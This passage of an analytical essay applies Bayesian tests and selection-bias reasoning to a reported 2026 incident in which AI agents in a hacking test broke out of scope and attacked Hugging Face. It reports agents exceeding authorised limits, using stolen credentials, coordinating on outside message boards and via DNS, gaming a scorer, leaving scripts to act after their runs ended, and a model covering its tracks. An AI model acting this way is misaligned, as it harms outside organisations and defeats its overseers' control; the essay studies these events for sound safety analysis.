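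Several of these readings are compatible. OpenAI could have trained a model that pursues scores too hard and then put it in a badly sealed test, so evidence of sloppiness is not evidence against Alexander's account. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic, which fits Alexander's account at least as well as Newport's. Evidence can more easily settle the narrower question of whether the agents thought they were allowed to attack Hugging Face.

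### Four tests for a single case

Political scientists often have to explain a single war or revolution, and they have terms for how strong the evidence is in such cases. Stephen Van Evera described four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. Andrew Bennett later restated them in terms of Bayes' rule. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the tests differ.

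| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

In a murder case, a quarrel between the suspect and the victim is a straw in the wind, meaning weak evidence of guilt. Being in town on the day is a hoop test, because a suspect who was abroad is almost certainly innocent, while one who was in town remains a suspect. A witness who saw the suspect holding a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but the lack of such a witness hardly helps the suspect, since most murderers avoid being seen. Clear film of the killer's face is doubly decisive because it shows either that the suspect is the killer or that he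 is not.

The claim that OpenAI staged the break-in as marketing must pass a hoop test, because a company staging a stunt would need to keep control of it. Platformer cited OpenAI's delay in noticing the attack and the involvement of law enforcement as evidence against the claim. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said that the company paused training afterwards, which would be expensive for a marketing stunt. A believer could reply that OpenAI staged the delay and lied about the pause, but no evidence can support a theory that would fit any evidence.

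Stamos's reading must also pass a hoop test, since it can be true only if the instructions at least left room for the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was instructed to exploit its target only through the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. This rules out the literal version of his reading. A looser version remains possible, in which the agents misunderstood their limits, perhaps because a hacking test suggests that hacking is acceptable.

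The agents' recorded reasoning comes closer to a smoking gun against this looser version. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. An agent that thought it had permission would be unlikely to write either remark. If no agent had written such a remark, that would have been only weak evidence that they thought they had permission, because an agent may not write down every limit it recognises.

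A doubly decisive test is rare in a single case. The closest to one here would be to rerun the internal research model with instructions that expressly forbid touching outside systems, but OpenAI has deactivated the model.

Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who have written extensively on Bayesian methods for single cases, prefer to estimate the likelihood ratio directly, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree and depends on which rival explanation is being considered. The remarks about scope, for example, are strong evidence against an honest misunderstanding but almost no evidence against Newport's claim that OpenAI was careless, because either a careless or a careful company could have a model that writes such remarks.

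### A worked example

The following calculation compares two explanations using illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured:

- A: the agents had been "trained to pursue scores past stated limits"
- B: each agent "acted within what it took to be permitted".

Suppose an analyst starts by thinking B twice as likely as A, because a hacking test invites misunderstanding. The prior odds are 1:2. She then judges that a break-in like this one had a probability of 0.3 under A and 0.2 under B:

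1/2 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.75, so the odds are 0.75:1

Next she learns that agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. She gives this a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B:

0.75 × 0.8/0.1 = 6, so the odds are 6:1

If A and B are the only possibilities, the break-in raised the probability of A from 33% to 43%, and the recorded reasoning then raised it to 86%. The break-in made the headlines, but it multiplied the odds of A by only 1.5, while the recorded reasoning multiplied them by 8. An analyst who knew only about the break-in would still think B more likely. Everyone who wrote in July was in roughly this position, so any great confidence they had about what the agents believed must have come mostly from their priors.

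The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Final odds, A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6:1 | 86% |
| Prior odds of 1:10 | 1.2:1 | 55% |
| Prior odds of 1:1 | 12:1 | 92% |
| Break-in equally probable under A and B | 4:1 | 80% |
| Recorded reasoning has a probability of 0.4 under B | 1.5:1 | 60% |
| Recorded reasoning has a probability of 0.01 under B | 60:1 | 98% |

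Ignoring the break-in altogether makes little difference to the result, and neither would reducing its ratio make much difference if somebody had picked the incident for its fit with A. The result depends much more on how often an agent that believed it had permission would write that it lacked permission. An analyst should therefore put most of her effort into estimating that number.

The figure could reasonably be higher than 0.1. "Out of scope" might mean only that the attack was not the intended solution, rather than that somebody had forbidden it. AI analysts also found many of the quotations and may have misread some.

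The agents' behaviour is a reason to put it lower, because they could recognise limits, even if most of them seldom acted on them. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to do either on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset for access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

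Wijk and colleagues also had AI analysts search 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts for signs that agents knew their behaviour was unintended. The analysts found many such signs, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. If half of the agents had thought it was, even a sample of 10 would almost certainly have included one. But if one agent in 20 had thought so, a sample of 10 would have included none of them 60% of the time, and a sample of 30 would have included none 21% of the time. The search is good evidence about most of the agents, provided the analysts read the transcripts correctly, but it can't rule out that a minority thought the attack was part of the task.

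### A missing explanation

The 6:1 odds compare only A and B, and there may be a better explanation than either. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Perhaps they overstepped their limits mainly because other agents asked them to.

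Call this explanation C, and suppose that it starts out as probable as A and predicts both pieces of evidence equally well. Multiplying each prior by its two likelihoods gives:

A: 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

B: 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04

C: 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

A is still six times as likely as B, but its probability has fallen from 86% to 46%. Telling A from C requires evidence that is more likely under one than the other. An AI analyst tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, a direct assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. This favours A as the more common motive. However, the investigators had no time to check the tags, and an agent may have taken up the scorer as a goal because the message board was full of messages about it.

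### When the pieces of evidence overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. In the example, 0.8 and 0.1 have to be the probabilities of the recorded reasoning under the two explanations, given that the break-in had happened. An analyst who forgets this can become very confident by counting the same evidence repeatedly.

Suppose she finds a second agent that wrote much the same as the first. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and they had similar tasks and read the same messages. Once one has called the attack out of scope, a similar remark from another is likely under either explanation, with a probability of perhaps 0.95 under A and 0.8 under B. The second remark therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.2, which raises them from 6:1 to about 7:1, whereas multiplying by 8 again would give 48:1.

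OpenAI's September conclusion also overlaps with the earlier evidence. The admission is more credible because it is embarrassing, but OpenAI was interpreting the same agents' behaviour, and its technical report drew partly on the findings of Wijk and colleagues. Treating the company and the investigators as independent sources would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

An experiment at Anthropic, which Financiarul also describes, is more independent. Anthropic gave a model tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. Afterwards the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This shows that rewarding shortcuts can produce behaviour like that of July, which is a reason to raise the prior for A. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's training had rewarded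 similar shortcuts, and the August investigation was not allowed to pursue that question.

### What the break-in reveals about alignment training

Shlegeris's warning can also be put as a likelihood ratio. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of such a break-in after adequate alignment training and a 30% chance after inadequate training or none. If OpenAI gave the internal research model its usual training, the break-in favours "the usual training is inadequate" over "the usual training is adequate" by 15 to 1. If OpenAI gave it none, the chance was 30% however good the usual training is, so the ratio is 1.

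An analyst who thinks these two cases equally likely has to average the probabilities before dividing:

If the usual training is adequate: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

If it is inadequate: 30%

The ratio is about 1.9. The evidence is much weaker because we don't know how OpenAI trained the model, so Shlegeris was right in July to call the popular inference invalid.

The August investigation supplied some of the missing information. Wijk and colleagues understood that the internal research model was not "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse, but OpenAI redacted some details of its training. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly released, so it had presumably received OpenAI's normal alignment training. Its part in the attack is therefore better evidence than the internal model's that this training has gaps.

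Even so, the Sol agents were a small minority on a message board where the internal model's agents were already attacking Hugging Face, and they might not have started such an attack on their own. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking by Sol, which the investigators thought would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The filters are separate from Sol's training, so they could have prevented harm without making Sol behave better.

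### Prediction and accommodation

Supporters of *AI 2027* can say that it described the mechanism in April 2025, whereas its critics explained the break-in afterwards. Philosophers distinguish between predicting a fact and accommodating it (fitting a theory to a fact already known), and they disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for prediction. Bayes' rule has no term for when someone thought of a theory, so it seems the order should not matter.

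The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that it matters indirectly whether a theory came before or after the facts it explains. Somebody who already knows the facts has a motive to adjust the theory, or the reasoning that links it to the facts, to make them fit, while somebody making a prediction doesn't know which adjustments would help. Readers usually can't see how much was adjusted, so a successful prediction gives them reason to think it was less.

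Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reached a similar view. Suppose one researcher draws a curve through 20 data points, and another draws a curve through 10 and correctly predicts the other 10. The first may have overfitted, drawing a curve that follows every accidental error in the data. The second researcher's correct predictions are evidence that she avoided this. But if readers can see that the first researcher also guarded against overfitting, for example by preferring simple curves, they have much less reason to care that he saw all the data before drawing his curve.

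How strongly an AI incident supports a theory therefore depends partly on how much freedom the theorist had to adjust the theory to fit it. *AI 2027* came out 15 months before the event, so nobody could have fitted it to what happened. But Alexander acknowledged that AI systems had been devising strange ways to cheat on tests for years. The theory had already accommodated cheating, so its remaining prediction was that the cheating would extend to serious attacks on outsiders. The theory also allows for goals at several levels, which makes it compatible with many kinds of misbehaviour. If a theory spreads its probability evenly over ten kinds of act, it can give each at most 10%, so any one of them supports it less than it would support a theory that specifically predicted that act.

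Newport gave his explanation after the incident, but he had less room to adjust it to fit the events than that timing suggests. The test's creators had already reported that agents often ignored the suggested method, so he could not have invented that fact to suit his case.

The August findings allow a fairer comparison, because nobody writing in July could fit a theory to them. They resemble the 10 data points the second researcher had not seen. Alexander had left open whether the model knew it was breaking the rules, but he thought it could have. He cited a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found an answer key, and Anthropic's readings of its internal activity suggested that it was then planning to cover its tracks. The agents' remarks about scope modestly support his view. They fit less easily with Newport's statement that there was no "rogue" agent, though he could reply that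 a model can write about a rule without having any intentions.

The agents' willingness to risk their own tasks for one another fits Alexander's account less well. A model that pursues success at its own task should avoid such risks, although a broader goal of increasing the group's abilities might explain them. The sacrifices don't support Newport's emphasis on unpredictability, because it would have fit equally well if the agents had made none.

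### How far the support spreads

Some commentators took the incident as evidence for much larger claims about AI. Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, wrote that a sandbox escape was exactly what "doomers" had predicted, and that their other predictions were therefore more likely too, including that AI systems would copy themselves across the internet and try to neutralise humans.

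A successful prediction raises the probability of a theorist's other predictions only if something connects them. Suppose an analyst thinks AI agents have a 10% chance of seriously resisting human control if A is true, and a 2% chance if A is false. When the probability of A rises from 33% to 86%, as in the worked example, the probability of serious resistance rises from 4.7% to 8.9%. This near doubling may be a good reason for precautions, but serious resistance is still far less likely than A.

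According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen drew some reassurance from the limited harm. Alexander objected that a mild cough is no reason to relax about early-stage cancer, since the first sign of a growing danger is often mild. He was right that the evidence is weak, but a mild first incident is still slight evidence that the danger is small. If a first incident would be mild 70% of the time when the danger is great and 95% of the time when it is small, a mild one multiplies the odds of great danger by 0.74.

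### Whether the incident tested instrumental convergence

Pueyo linked a sandbox escape to a threat to humanity through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A well-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers all the resources it can and stops people from switching it off, because both help it make paperclips.

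In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström used the paperclip maximiser to answer Buckley's claim that the models did not go rogue. Häggström accepted most of Buckley's facts, including that the models had not replaced the objective OpenAI gave them, but pointed out that the paperclip maximiser doesn't replace its objective either. If "not rogue" covers a machine that destroys the world while following its instructions, the phrase should not comfort anybody. This is a good answer to Buckley's choice of words, because it shows that an AI could be dangerous without inventing its own goals. It doesn't show that these agents sought power or survival as the theory predicts.

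The agents sought resources. They took over a customer's rented computing environment to get better internet access, and by 13 July they had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. The AI analyst found that 66 of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But ordinary hacking also involves collecting credentials, and OpenAI was testing these agents for hacking skill. Their behaviour was likely whether or not instrumental convergence is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

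The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. In one group of experiments, agents tried crashing their own target programs to see whether an easier version would load. An agent whose experiment failed would lose its target for good and almost certainly fail its task. One agent volunteered, was told it could proceed if it accepted "permadeath", and went ahead. Another agreed to a similar experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and apparently gave in after being told that the result would "save hundreds". A third deleted a script meant to gather information for the others because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

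The theory predicts that agents will protect themselves only when this helps them reach a goal, so these sacrifices are not strong evidence against a drive for self-preservation. Many of the volunteers believed that they would fail anyway, because the answer already appeared in their transcripts, so carrying on had little value for them. If an agent's goal was for the whole group to succeed, losing one member could even help. Because the theory can explain both self-protection and self-sacrifice, neither supports it much unless somebody has first established what the goal was.

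The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that instrumental convergence is an inevitable result of greater intelligence. He points out that a chess engine plays only to win, yet doesn't mind being switched off just before checkmate. He found no evidence that the agent behind the attack cared about its own existence apart from its task, or that it resisted shutdown. He also thinks that programmers can make every goal conditional on further instructions. But he takes seriously the possibility that models will imitate self-preservation because they learn from human writing, and he thinks it could be impossible to tell the imitation from the real thing by behaviour.

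The chess engine is a weak comparison because it can only choose moves on a board, and no legal move affects the off switch. An agent that can run code on its developer's systems may be able to affect its off switch. The lack of resistance in July is also weak evidence, since the agents had little opportunity to resist. Many stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently without warning. When Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later, one considered creating a new credential but decided to wait. Boudry wrote that the intervention by Hugging Face's security team "was the end of it", but OpenAI has since said that agents kept compromising its own infrastructure until 19 July.

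Some agents also acted to influence what would happen after they had stopped. The one that founded the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. Others left scripts that would send information about the scorer to the board after their own runs ended. This counts somewhat against Boudry's view that nothing suggested the agents cared about outliving the task, although they were trying to preserve their work rather than themselves.

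Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different goals, but nearly all of these agents had the same goal of passing a hacking test. A better test would give agents a range of unrelated goals that they could achieve honestly, announce a shutdown before they had finished, and leave them a way to interfere with it. Researchers could then see whether agents with different goals interfered, and whether they stopped doing so when finishing the task no longer depended on staying on.

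## How an incident comes to be noticed and chosen

Bayes' rule works on evidence the analyst already has, but how she got that evidence affects how much she can learn from it. Alexander and Newport wrote about the Hugging Face incident because it was in the news, not because it was drawn at random from everything that AI agents did in July 2026. It was in the news because it was severe, its victim was another company, and it resembled a story that people already knew. All of this makes the incident less typical of what agents do, and the resemblance also makes it likely to fit somebody's theory.

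### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to see the harm (detection) and recognise an AI system as its source (attribution). A record must survive (recording) and reach a person who reports it (disclosure). A database must then pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit that database's definition of an incident (scope).

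One incident in 2026 was nearly missed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian health services portal without authorisation and opened some private files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September.

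Attribution was easy in this case because OpenAI was searching its own logs, which had survived. The portal's staff would have found it much harder to tell an AI agent from any other intruder. The scope filter might still exclude the event from a database that requires actual harm, because the Australian authorities said that the agent had not reached any individual's personal data.

With other events, the problem was how people responded to the evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the monitoring tool behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June had worked, but the staff on call let the test continue. Mediafax described a similar problem in September, when OpenAI found that some agents had reached outside services through DNS, the system that computers use to look up web addresses. In some cases, OpenAI had taken an agent's failure to get the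 information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had never reached the service.

Agents had been using DseWiki, a German wiki, as a message board, and in June its moderators began deleting their pages. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The outside researchers who investigated inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. If they were right, the event passed the first two filters inside OpenAI but did not pass the disclosure filter until the researchers published their findings in September.

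Because an event has to pass every filter, small differences between events multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dramatic event passes each filter with a probability of 0.9, and a dull one with a probability of 0.5:

Dramatic event: 0.9⁶ = about 53%

Dull event: 0.5⁶ = about 1.6%

The dramatic event is 34 times as likely as the dull one to enter the database, even though it is less than twice as likely to pass any single filter. If the two kinds happened equally often, 97% of the entries would be dramatic. If the database held equal numbers of each, dull events would actually be 34 times as common.

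By the same calculation, a change in one filter can look like a change in how often failures happen. If companies start searching their old logs, and this raises a dull event's chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of dull entries will rise by 80% even if the number of failures stays the same.

The Hugging Face incident was noticed and made public quickly, partly because the victim had its own security team and its own reasons to publish. In May, an OpenAI team noticed the use of a message board, but this had harmed nobody outside the company, and it stayed private until August.

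### What the databases draw on

Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The database treats the whole Hugging Face incident, with its 700 attackers, as one entry. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which takes clusters of news articles from a commercial platform and uses language models to sort them. A third collection, AIAAIC, also covers controversies, such as disputes over the data used to train a model.

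When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Part of the gap arises because the monitor may create separate entries for the same event when articles about it appear more than four days apart.

Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or had failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They also used OpenAI's published percentages and various usage figures to estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

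The problem therefore grew almost tenfold, threefold or 1.7-fold, depending on the method. The estimate of conversations is rough, because it applies OpenAI's percentages to every company's chatbots. It also counts harmful replies, whereas the databases mostly record deaths and injuries. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the databases would have recorded only a tiny fraction of the conversations.

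Entries can also keep the first account of an event after a better one is available. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the breach involved no theft of customer data. This seems inconsistent with Hugging Face's finding that the agents had opened five customer datasets.

A few people choose much of what is submitted to the AI Incident Database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database as of May 2024. One of them, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 23%, and he later edited the entry on the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that AI is ultimately uncontrollable, had submitted 29 incidents. There is nothing improper about this, and editors review every submission,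 but the list partly reflects what a few people read and thought worth sending.

The articles they sent came mainly from American and British news outlets, most often the Guardian. In AIAAIC's collection, 47% of the incidents were in the United States and 2% in India. The number of contributors has grown since then, at least for the AI Incident Database, which by 2026 had received 4,932 submissions from 123 named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones.

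*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The most common cause was malicious use by people, which contributed to 198 of them. Li and colleagues warned that this may partly reflect what gets reported, because deepfakes are sensational and easy for the public to understand. Harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, have no single date and seldom appear in the databases. Failures during development are probably under-reported too, since companies have little reason to publish them. The Hugging Face incident was a failure during development, and it might have stayed out of the databases for much longer if it had not had a victim outside OpenAI.

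*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three databases and compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. The filings are meant for investors, so the low figure is not very surprising, but they are among the few places where American companies must disclose their AI risks.

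Most of this research infers the direction of the biases without measuring their size. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing biases. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. They suspect that under-reporting dominates, but nobody can correct a database for these biases without measuring them.

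### Studying only the failures

Even a complete list of failures would leave out the cases where nothing went wrong, and without those an analyst can't tell what causes failure. The political scientist Barbara Geddes made this argument in 1990. Some scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments had repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a much larger group of developing countries, including those that had grown slowly, the relationship largely disappeared, because many governments that had repressed unions had seen little growth.

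Someone who reads only the transcripts of agents that attacked Hugging Face could make the same mistake. Most of those agents had tasks they could not solve, so she might conclude that an impossible task turns an agent into an attacker. There is good evidence for part of this conclusion. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Because this comparison covers the whole test, it suggests that agents with such tasks were more likely to end up on the board.

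It doesn't explain why most of the agents with unsolved tasks stayed off the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and divided the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 had one of the unsolved tasks. At most 1,200 of those used the board, which leaves more than 3,000 that did something else. They may have given up honestly, cheated alone, or run out of time before they noticed the other agents. Each possibility would suggest a different way of preventing the next attack.

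The August investigation can't distinguish between them because of how OpenAI selected the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues first received about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. OpenAI later supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for the message board's address followed by the two letters that began agents' messages. The second search was better because it also found agents that had used the board without attacking anybody, but agents that never joined the board were still absent.

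The second set included agents that had not attacked, so an analyst could use it to compare the models' attack rates, which the first 285 transcripts did not allow. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the 700 attackers. From these rounded figures, roughly 35 of the 122 Sol agents joined the attack (29%), compared with roughly 665 of the 1,074 agents running the internal research model (62%). Sol may be less likely to attack under the same conditions, or its agents may have had smaller budgets or run at quieter times.

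The missing agents also affect how to interpret the finding that over 90% of the agents on the board soon joined the attack. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat through Artifactory, and one that admitted defeat was much less likely to come across it. The 90% is therefore a rate among agents most of which had already started to break the rules, and it doesn't show that nine in ten AI agents will help with a crime if other agents suggest it.

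The investigators tested for completeness by starting from messages on the board. They could therefore detect missing agents only if those agents had posted there, so the test does not help with this problem.

### Picking the case that fits best

Selection can also happen after an incident is public, when a writer looks for an example. Suppose that under one theory of AI, 2% of incidents would match a certain description, such as an agent attacking outsiders in order to pass a test. Under a rival theory, 0.5% would. If an analyst draws one incident at random and it matches, the likelihood ratio is:

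0.02 / 0.005 = 4

Now suppose that she goes through 200 incidents, finds one that matches and writes an essay about it. Her readers have learnt only that there was at least one match among the 200:

First theory: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = about 0.98

Rival theory: 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = about 0.63

Likelihood ratio: 0.98 / 0.63 = about 1.6

The incident may be identical in both essays, but the ratio in favour of the first theory has fallen from 4 to 1.6. If she had searched all 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, the ratio would be almost exactly 1, because she would almost certainly find a match under either theory.

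She could recover much of the lost information by reporting how many of the 200 matched. We would expect four matches under the first theory and one match under the rival theory.

| Matches among 200 incidents | Likelihood ratio, first theory to rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 13 |

If there was only one match, the full count favours the rival by about 5 to 1, so the essay about that match would have pointed readers towards the wrong theory. The table assumes that the incidents are independent and that the 200 are a fair sample. If the matching incidents are dramatic and the others dull, the six filters will have inflated the number of matches whichever theory is true.

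Selection bias is less of a concern with Alexander's main example, the Hugging Face incident, because he did not search a database for it and writers on AI were widely discussing it that week. His supporting example, GPT-5.1's habit of using a calculator to add 1 and 1, deserves more suspicion, because AI models have many known oddities and he could choose any of them. A sceptic could likewise fill an essay with incidents caused by a wrong setting or a leaked password.

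The way an incident was chosen also has less effect on the reliability of evidence found later within it, such as the agents' recorded reasoning. But AI analysts picked out many of the extracts from that reasoning, so the investigators' small search of randomly chosen transcripts is a valuable check on that selection.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic checked its own past tests for similar events, published three incidents on 30 July and encouraged other AI companies to do the same. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that the three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026).

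OpenAI and outside experts were also examining logs from earlier in the year, according to three sources cited in Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens*. Reuters could not establish how many incidents OpenAI and the experts had found. OpenAI's technical report in late August added a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and an account at another service to the list of those affected.

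In September, much of the news came from outsiders. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported on 9 September that six sets of independent investigators had traced OpenAI's agents to more than 10 websites that the company had not disclosed. The agents had used the sites to communicate. The reporters thought this fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. OpenAI replied that its review had so far found nothing comparable in severity or scale to the Hugging Face incident, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

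Later that month OpenAI published six more cases and a new procedure for reporting them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quoted OpenAI's admission that earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* listed the dates OpenAI had discovered the cases, and several went back to 25 May.

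In late September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about its agents' unwanted activity, and by early October the number had passed 100, as Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported. OpenAI was still reviewing around 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months. Its search is hard to compare with Anthropic's because a volume of data can't be converted into a number of runs. California's figure of more than 80 is a different measure again, because it is a count of losses of control in testing.

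These reports form a wave beginning in July when plotted by publication date, but a different pattern when plotted by the date of the events.

| Event | When it happened | When the company found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | After 21 July | 30 July |
| A model uses an exposed key while looking up earnings in a Californian county | By 25 May | 25 May | September |
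| Agents use a German wiki as a message board | By June | Not established | September |
| An agent enters the Australian health portal | 18 June | 11 August | September |
| An unreleased model inserts unrelated instructions into its own summaries | By 9 August | 9 August | September |
| An agent reaches an outside chatbot through DNS | 20 September | Within about 15 minutes | Late September |

All but the last two incidents happened before OpenAI's July announcement, and both companies found some of them only because they went back to look. When news of one incident prompts people to check for others, they can find several older ones at about the same time, which can look like a sudden increase.

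Suppose that 20 incidents happen every quarter. In the spring, companies notice 10% of them and publish those 2. In the summer, they search properly and find 12 of the new incidents (60%) and about 11 of the 18 they missed in the spring (also 60%). If they publish all of these, the number published per quarter rises from 2 to about 23, even though the number of incidents that happen each quarter hasn't changed.

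Trout and colleagues found that OpenAI's content moderation actions and related reports grew about fivefold between 2024 and 2025, nearly as fast as the number of messages its users sent. They suggested that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so the count can rise even while the harm per message falls.

But a real increase is also plausible. OpenAI's explanation, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* took from Axios, was that its security controls had been insufficient and its models had advanced faster than it expected. The most severe incidents provide a rough check, because they are easily noticed and reported even when nobody is looking for them. If agents had carried out a break-in on the scale of the July attack a year earlier, the victim would probably have noticed. The lack of any such report is weak evidence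 that attacks this serious are new, since there has been only one. It doesn't show whether minor rule-breaking is new, and that could have been common for years.

Most of the rise in published incidents between July and September therefore probably came from searching and from a greater willingness to publish. How much came from more frequent failures is unknown. To find out, a company would have to apply the same search to equal numbers of comparable runs from two periods, such as the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Counts from before and after September 2026 will be especially hard to compare, because OpenAI's new procedure lets any employee flag a case, and the company has promised to publish the simplest ones within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI cautioned that its six reports do not reflect how often its models misbehave.

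### Allowing for selection

An analyst can't undo the filters, but she can state how she found and chose her case. For example, she might write, "I chose the Hugging Face incident because outsiders investigated it in detail, and OpenAI ranks it as the most severe of its kind." If she looked at other incidents first, she should say how many there were and how many matched her description, so that readers can work out the ratio. She should also say if she settled on a theory before looking for an example.

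She should also look for negative cases, runs that had the supposed cause but ended differently. The most useful ones resemble the failure in every other way. For the July attack, OpenAI could randomly sample a few hundred transcripts from agents that ran in the same week and had unsolved tasks but never used the board. If nearly all of them gave up honestly, contact with other agents would look like an important part of the cause. If most had tried to cheat alone, the board would matter mainly because it made their cheating more effective.

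Near misses are harder to collect because events that harmed nobody are rarely disclosed. Aviation partly solves this with a reporting system run by NASA, where pilots and others can confidentially report mistakes that did not end in an accident. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary and anonymous database for AI, run by the US standards agency NIST. The database would have its own biases, since careful organisations would probably submit more reports, but it would cover events that news articles miss.

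When the missing cases can't be recovered, an analyst can still report bounds. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded incidents as a lower bound, which is valid if duplicates and false reports have been removed. OpenAI had at least 27 losses of control in testing if California has correctly counted the cases the company made public, and at least 80 if the state's allegation is true.

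To give an upper figure, an analyst must judge how many cases go unpublished. If the analyst thinks that between 5% and 50% of such cases become public, 27 published cases imply a total of between 54 and 540. That range is wide, but it is more informative than either 27 or 80 alone, and readers can dispute the 5% assumption. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

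## Why one incident gives no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, so even an exact count of incidents is not enough to calculate one. In the Hugging Face incident, at least three numbers could serve as the exposure.

| Group of agents | Size of group | Agents that joined the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the message board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | At least 480 | Over 90% |
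| Used the board at any time from 8 to 13 July | About 1,200 | About 700 | About 58% |
| Launched on ExploitGym tasks | Tens of thousands | About 700 | 3.5% if there were 20,000; 0.8% if there were 90,000 |

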